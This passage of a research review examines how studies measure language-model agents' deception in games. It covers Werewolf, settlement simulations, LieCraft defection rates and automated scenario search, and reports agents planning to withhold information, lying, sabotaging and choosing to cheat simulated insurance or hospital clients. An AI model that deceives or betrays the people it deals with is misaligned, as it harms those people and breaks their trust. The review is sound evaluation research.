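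The researchers varied the agents' goals. In one condition, all four had the goal of helping the settlement survive. In another, each had the goal of ending up with the most resources. The mixed condition had two cooperative agents, one competitive agent, and one whose goal was to visit every region. The researchers ran each condition 50 times. The table combines figures from Shi's thesis.

| | Cooperative | Mixed | Competitive |
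|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Share of checkable messages classed as deceptive | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Share of agents' rounds with premeditated deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Share of those rounds with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

The competitive agents wrote about half as many messages as the cooperative ones and planned to deceive much more often. In nearly all the rounds where they planned to deceive, they intended to withhold information, and either stayed silent or sent a true but incomplete report. Someone who read only the messages would have missed these plans.

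These rounds may not all have involved deception. A language model judged whether each plan was deceptive, but it wasn't shown what the agent had seen. If an agent in an empty region wrote "I won't share anything" and sent no message, the rules would count this as premeditated deception, even though the agent had nothing to hide. Silence about a real discovery may also leave others uninformed without giving them a false belief.

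The prompt also asked for these plans. The template in the thesis requests "your strategy, including what you will/won't share," although Shi and colleagues describe their prompts as making no reference to deception or strategy. Agents could word their messages as they liked, but they had to label each one as a report about a region or a promise to another agent.

The high rate of deceptive messages among cooperative agents may be partly due to how fabrications were counted. Any claim about a region the sender had never visited counted as a fabrication, even if another agent had truthfully told the sender about it. Passing on accurate information could therefore be counted as lying, and cooperative agents talked the most. This doesn't explain every case, because 15.3 percent of their messages were fabrications in the first round, before they had heard anything to pass on. But the rate roughly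 doubled by the last round, and some of the increase may come from agents repeating what others had told them.

### How a required statement turns withholding into a lie

Suppose an agent finds gold in the Mines and wants to keep it. If messages are optional, it can say nothing, and a count of its lies would be zero. If the rules require a report on what it found, it must reveal the gold or make a false or misleading report, so the count would probably be one, even though its wish to keep the gold is the same. Similarly, a player in *When Agents Lie* who wants to order the expensive meal without warning the others has to announce something else.

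This may explain part of the contrast between the two studies, but they differ in many other ways:

- The announcement games gave players exact payoffs, while the settlement agents had a one-sentence goal.
- Players in the announcement games had only their intentions to hide, while the settlement agents also had private information about their surroundings.
- The announcement study compared what players said with what they did, while the settlement study compared messages with what the sender had seen.
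- The first study used three models and the second used only GPT-5.4.

Shi acknowledges that the results don't show which difference matters. A cleaner test would add a "say nothing" option to the Diner's Dilemma and change nothing else, or require a report every round in the settlement game.

The headline percentages also have different denominators. The rates above 90 percent in *When Agents Lie* are shares of broken announcements, while the 24.65 percent for competitive agents is a share of all their rounds. Another 6.15 percent of those rounds contained deception without a matching plan. So 80 percent of the competitive agents' rounds that Shi counts as deceptive were premeditated, which is close to the share in the announcement games. For cooperative agents, the figure is only 19 percent. Competitive agents don't seem to have planned less when they could stay silent, but their plans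 took a different form.

Agents may also deceive more in private. Shi classed 43.7 percent of the competitive agents' private messages as deceptive, compared with 16.3 percent of their public ones. The gap is uncertain because these agents sent only 87 private messages, but a game with only public messages would have hidden it.

### Who speaks next?

With round-robin speech, players talk in a fixed order, so a researcher knows what each one had heard before it spoke. In one version of the Diner's Dilemma, *When Agents Lie* placed one Llama among four copies of GPT-5.2. Hearing everyone else first did not help Llama, which averaged 0.82 points per round when it announced first and 0.23 when it announced last. The GPT-5.2 players averaged more than 2 points in both cases.

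Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment while GPT-5.2 treats it as cheap talk. If so, the fixed format hid a difference in how the two models interpreted its messages, as happened with the private codes in Hanabi. But when Llama played with copies of itself, the players announced "expensive" and still ordered "cheap," so it didn't take announcements at face value there. Giving Llama scripted announcements and varying only their content would show how closely its orders follow them.

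A fixed speaking order hides which players want to speak. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), players bid for each turn, and the highest bidder speaks. A bid of 0 means the player would rather listen, and a bid of 4 means someone has addressed the player directly and it must respond. A random draw settles ties, with better odds for players the last speaker mentioned. In one game, after the Seer exposed a Werewolf called Ginger, Ginger and her fellow Werewolf Jackson both bid 4, while the rest of the village bid 0 or 2. Round-robin speech would have given all of them a turn and hidden the Werewolves' urgency.

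However, the instructions partly determine the bids. About 40 percent of bids from players who had just been mentioned were 4s, but the instructions tell players to bid 4 when someone addresses them. Jackson's bid is more revealing because he was defending someone else.

The limit of eight turns per debate also means that when one side speaks more, the other has to speak less. In ten games between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round and the Gemini villagers facing them spoke 4.86 times. When the roles were reversed, Gemini Werewolves spoke 1.75 times and GPT-4 villagers 6.25 times. Bailis and colleagues suggest that Gemini villagers did well partly because the talkative GPT-4 Werewolves gave them more chances to notice something suspicious. Ten games are too few to confirm this, and both models are now old.

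After every speech, the researchers also asked players how they would vote and, as in MafiaScope, kept the answers out of the game. This method would work with any speaking order.

Asynchronous Mafia has no turns. Players write in a group chat whenever they like, and the software repeatedly prompts an agent to either send a message now or wait. Researchers can see how quickly a player answers an accusation, whether it interrupts, and how long it stays silent. These timings are harder to interpret than bids, since a late reply may only mean that the model runs slowly or that the software checks the chat too rarely. Two runs of the same game may also unfold differently because one message arrived a second later.

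### Who scores a free conversation?

Free-form talk avoids many of these restrictions, but researchers then have to determine what each message means. They usually use another language model for this, and it makes mistakes. *Werewolf Arena* used Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the contestants, to identify when a Seer revealed a role. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* used GPT-5.1 as the only judge of whether the models knew they were breaking a promise.

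The settlement study shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Shi first searched the agents' plans for words such as "hide" and "private," and estimates that about 94 percent of the cases flagged were false alarms. Agents often wrote that they would be strategic and then reported honestly. Shi then used GPT-5.4 as the judge and estimates a false-alarm rate below 5 percent, based on a manual review. That estimate doesn't measure how many deceptive plans the judge missed. GPT-5.4 also judged plans written by copies of itself, which may phrase things as it does.

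The results aren't settled even with a language model as judge. In the thesis's main table, competitive agents premeditated deception in 24.65 percent of their rounds, but an appendix table gives 42.35 percent for the same model and goals. Shi mentions revisions to the classifier, which may explain the difference.

Researchers could measure a judge's errors with agents that, like the Werewolf players in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, put claims from a fixed grammar into ordinary words. The judge could read only the words and try to recover the claim, and a program could count how often the judge succeeds. This would work best for definite claims and less well for hints like Ben's, which have no original claim in the grammar to compare with.

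## Do results in one game carry over to others?

Like message formats and turn rules, the roles, win conditions and prompts that researchers choose can confine a result to one game. Researchers who assign a model the Werewolf role have already decided that it should deceive. The win condition rewards it for deceiving, and the prompt may encourage it further, as the menu of three lies in Mirakhor's harness does. Werewolf, Avalon and Diplomacy also have many published strategy guides, so a model may be repeating advice from its training text instead of working out how to mislead the particular players it faces.

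Skill at deceiving and willingness to deceive need separate tests, because a model could lie well in games but never lie without being asked to, or lie often but badly.

### Are good players good at every game?

He and colleagues had ten models play their 22 games against one another in every role, for 4,588 matches. They ranked the models by Elo in the 18 competitive games, which fall into five families. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how closely the ranking from each family would match a second ranking from the same amount of play.

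| Family | Example | Correlation with overall ranking | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | Werewolf | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Social strategy | Survivor | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Normal-form | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Bluffing | Liar's Dice | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Economic | Bargaining | 0.04 | 0.68 |

Hidden-role rankings had a 0.96 correlation with the overall ranking, partly because hidden-role games made up 43 percent of the games behind it. But they also had a 0.88 correlation with rankings in the social strategy games, where players openly form alliances and vote each other out. Skill seems to carry over between games that depend on group discussion and voting.

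Performance in hidden-role games carried over less well to bluffing games, although these also reward deception. Google's Gemma3-27B ranked third in hidden-role games and last in bluffing games. Gemma3-4B, a much smaller model from the same family, ranked eighth in hidden-role games and third in bluffing games.

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, came last overall but first in three games. One was Sheriff of Nottingham, a bluffing game where merchants try to get bags of goods past a sheriff and may offer bribes. Qwen3-1.7B won although it rarely bluffed. As a merchant, it smuggled contraband in only 2 percent of its bags, and as sheriff, it inspected 84 percent of the bags that came with a bribe. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20 percent of such bags and accepted the bribe for the rest, although 85 percent of bribed bags in the tournament held contraband.

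In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, then try to identify the Insider, the one player who knew it from the start. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the Insider usually had to name the word, which gave the Insider away. In the third game, the Minority Game, players try to choose the less popular of two options. No strategy can do much better than choosing at random, so finishing first is little evidence of skill.

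Even within one game, a model's skill depends on which side it plays. In The Resistance, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of the ten models on the good side, at 1296, and Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest, at 603. As evil players, they were almost equal, at 1076 and 1050. The game is balanced when everyone plays at random, so the rules don't explain these gaps.

The ten models' ratings in hidden-role games correlated at 0.76 to 0.90 with their scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning, and understanding what other people believe. The correlations are this high partly because the models varied so much in ability. Seven were open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. In such a group, the larger models tend to do better at most things. The correlations could be much weaker among today's leading models, none of which were tested.

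### Do lessons from one game help in another?

He and colleagues also tested transfer directly. A model played ten games against copies of itself, read the records, and wrote a strategy playbook for its own later use. The researchers prompted it for lessons that would apply to any social game, then gave the playbook to only one side in Werewolf, Spyfall or The Resistance.

When GPT-5-mini used a playbook based on the same game, its rating rose by an average of 51 points (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 90). Most of the gain came from Werewolf, where the Werewolves' win rate rose from 37 to 67 percent. With a playbook based on the other two games, its rating fell by 13 points, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-32B gained 22 points with the same-game playbook and lost 45 with the one based on other games, but only the loss was clearly more than chance. So the models learned something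 about particular games, but the playbooks they wrote didn't help in other hidden-role games. Training on many games might work better than written advice, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

Written advice can also do harm. GPT-5-mini wrote another playbook for The Resistance from the rules alone, advising the two evil players to fail every mission that included both of them. This exposed them both, and they won one game in 60. Memorized advice could therefore make a model look worse at deception as well as better.

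### How do agents do with unfamiliar partners?

Cross-play in Hanabi showed that an agent can do well with its training partners and badly with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested this with language models. The organizers supplied the models, and contestants wrote the harness around them. The agents faced tasks such as haggling, agreeing on a pub or organizing workers in text simulations run by another language model.

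Contestants could practice on public scenarios, but the final scenarios were new and included characters with unfamiliar strategies. In some scenarios, copies of the contestant's agent were the majority, while in others the agent was a newcomer and had to work out how the group already cooperated. Agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.

The contest is a better test of transfer than a score in one familiar game, but it measured cooperation, not deception. It was also limited because every scenario was built to offer a chance for mutual gain. Contestants knew this in advance, so they could design agents that always looked for one.

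*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a later competition that did include deception. In it, 944 agents from 76 teams competed in Secret Mafia, Codenames, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields. The organizers released the data, so researchers could check whether teams that did well in Secret Mafia also did well in the other games they entered.

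### Which models choose to deceive?

To measure a model's willingness to deceive, researchers have to let it refuse. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which five players secretly choose to be Cooperators or Defectors at the start of each mission. Only Defectors learn what everyone chose.

A mission has up to five rounds. In each round, every player secretly plays a card from a shared hand, and then they all talk. Cooperators earn points for cards that help the mission and for correctly accusing a Defector. Defectors earn points for harmful cards, plus a bonus if they play enough of them without the Cooperators catching any Defector. A Defector can blame a harmful card on bad luck, because Cooperators sometimes have to play them too. Even five perfect Cooperators would play three harmful cards in about 9 percent of missions.

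The game has the same rules under ten themes. In Fantasy, the players are on a quest. In Insurance, a Defector denies claims for profit, and in Hospital, a Defector secretly favors certain patients. The Criminal theme reverses the moral positions, because the group is committing a crime and a Defector helps the police. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often each model chose to defect, as a percentage. The realistic average covers the eight themes other than Fantasy and Criminal. Of those eight, Finance had the highest rate and Insurance the lowest.

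| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Realistic average | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 1 | 0 | Under 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 16 | 33 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88 | 17 | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 61 | 3 | 16 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 | 20 | 58 | 3 | 19 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen | 46 | 34 | 20 | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen3 | 43 | 43 | 28 | 27 | 15 |
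| Llama 3.1 | 43 | 52 | 11 | 28 | 40 |
| Gemma3-12B | 8 | 69 | 24 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemma3-27B | 15 | 85 | 0 | 45 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 87 | 77 | 79 | 84 |
| Average | 40 | 46 | 14 | 25 | 42 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. That conclusion is too strong for Claude, which hardly ever defected in the realistic themes.

Gemini defected most often, but Claude was the most successful Defector on the rare occasions when it chose the role. About nine in ten of those occasions were in the Fantasy and Criminal themes, so they are little evidence of how well Claude would deceive in a hospital. Gemini was also the most accurate at accusing Defectors, and across the twelve models, better accusers tended to be better Defectors.

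The researchers also tested open models that had been altered to refuse fewer requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often than the originals, while Qwen and Llama changed less. Yet the altered models were worse at achieving their goals, so their greater willingness to deceive didn't make them better at it.

### Does a realistic theme answer the "magic circle" objection?

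Game designers use the term "magic circle" for a space where players suspend the normal rules of social life. For example, a poker player who bluffs a friend hasn't betrayed the friendship. Olson and colleagues argue that models may likewise treat a game as permission to deceive, in which case their behavior in Diplomacy or Avalon is weak evidence of how they would behave at work.

The differences between themes give this objection some support. On average, models defected 40 percent of the time in Fantasy and 25 percent in the realistic themes, although the rules were the same. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 88 to 13 percent. A researcher who tested it only in Fantasy would have greatly overestimated how often it would cheat hospital patients or insurance customers.

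But the contrast between games and real life doesn't fully explain the difference. The two Gemma models defected less in Fantasy than in the realistic themes, and the average defection rate was higher in Finance than in Fantasy. Perhaps some models treat profiting from a volatile market as ordinary business. A purely moral explanation also fits the Criminal theme poorly, since Claude stayed loyal to the criminals 74 percent of the time.

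The Insurance version changes the theme but is still a game, with missions, votes, roles to choose from and points to win, and the researchers set the rewards to make defecting tempting. Gemini's 77 percent in Insurance may mean that it would cheat customers, or only that it recognized a game and tried to win. Claude's zero is also ambiguous, because a model that recognizes an ethics test may behave better than usual.

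Models are less likely to have memorized strategies for *LieCraft*, because nobody had published a guide to its rules. But its missions, rotating leaders and hidden saboteurs resemble those in The Resistance, so some advice for that game would still apply.

### Can software find the situations in which models deceive?

Ten themes cover only ten situations, all chosen by the researchers. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) automates the search for situations. A researcher describes a behavior, such as deception, in ordinary language. A language model breaks it into narrower behaviors and writes criteria for recognizing it. Given other prompts, a language model selects suitable games from a catalog of 135, invents new ones, and proposes changes to the rules, the opponents or the player's instructions. A coding agent then builds each version, and the software checks that it works.

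In the altered version of one trading game, for example, the player's trades could themselves mislead its partner about which resource the player wanted. If the player made unfavorable trades for a different resource, the partner would put a lower value on the one the player was really after. The tested models attempted this kind of deception in none of 14 games of the original version and five of 14 games of the altered one.

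Gu and colleagues built 204 scenarios for six behaviors and tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They left out Claude because it refused to take part in some scenarios. The table shows how often models attempted each behavior and, for the 60 scenarios with a comparable original game, the change from that game in percentage points.

| Behavior | Attempt rate | Change from original game | 95% confidence interval |
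|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | +14.7 | −2.7 to 35.1 |
| Deception | 54.8% | +5.9 | −4.5 to 17.6 |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | +9.4 | −15.2 to 31.9 |
| Sabotage | 43.1% | +16.0 | 2.0 to 32.0 |
| Exploiting a loophole | 30.3% | +20.0 | 1.1 to 44.4 |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | −0.2 | −4.3 to 3.8 |

Averaged over all six behaviors, the changes raised attempts by 10.9 points, which is unlikely to be chance. For deception and betrayal, the intervals include zero, so the search may not have made either more common. The high attempt rates for these two behaviors also don't show how often models deceive in general, because the software kept only scenarios that gave models an opportunity to do so.

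The prompt's wording mattered about as much as the changes to the games. The main results come from models instructed to "play to win the game." Adding an instruction to explore the game's mechanics for ways to win raised the average attempt rate by about ten points, with increases of 9.2 points for deception and 12.9 for betrayal.

Automated tests also keep some of the limits of hand-made ones, through their definitions. Gu and colleagues count deception only if a player tries to keep up a false belief over several turns, so one decisive lie just before a vote might not count. Cooperation counted as successful only if it benefited both sides, which the judge sometimes took to mean winning. In Avalon, players cooperated in 15 games, but the judge called only two of these successes, mostly because a player who had cooperated was later assassinated. GPT-5.6 Sol also invented the new games and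 built the scenarios, so the search can find only situations that the model can devise and program.

Gu and colleagues then tried to predict, from a description of a game, whether a model would attempt a given behavior in it. They used results from 64 games to make forecasts for 16 others. Forecasting each behavior's average rate gave a mean squared error of 0.214, and their best method reduced this only to 0.197, a gain that could be due to chance. For deception, that method had a much lower error than the average rate did (0.153 against 0.254), but for betrayal its error was slightly higher. Results from the 64 games were therefore only a limited guide to what the same models would do in new ones.

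### Do game scores predict conduct outside games?

Little evidence connects any of these scores to how models behave outside games. According to He and colleagues, their results don't establish that the skills transfer to dealings with people. Gu and colleagues give a similar warning.

The closest evidence concerns keeping secrets. In Chameleon and Spyfall, all players but one know a secret, which is a word in Chameleon and a location in Spyfall, and they try to show each other that they know it without giving it away. The models that kept these secrets best also tended to score well on PrivacyLens, which tests whether a model recognizes that sharing private information would be inappropriate. The correlations were 0.76 for Chameleon and 0.65 for Spyfall. Ratings in hidden-role games had a correlation of only 0.32 with the same test, so how well a model kept secrets during a game predicted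 its PrivacyLens score better than whether it won.

With only ten models, though, a correlation of 0.65 is about the smallest that would usually count as more than chance. A second privacy test, ConfAIde, gave correlations of −0.32 and 0.09, which rose to 0.37 and 0.73 when the researchers scored only the reply the model wrote for a character. Neither privacy test records what models did with anyone's real private information. A model that reveals a secret word may also be careless, so the leak is not evidence of whether it would deceive someone on purpose.

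Researchers could test this directly by giving the models from *LieCraft* an ordinary job, such as handling insurance claims, without roles, points or opponents. They could compare what each model told customers with the claim records, then check whether the models that defected most in the Insurance theme also misled customers most often.
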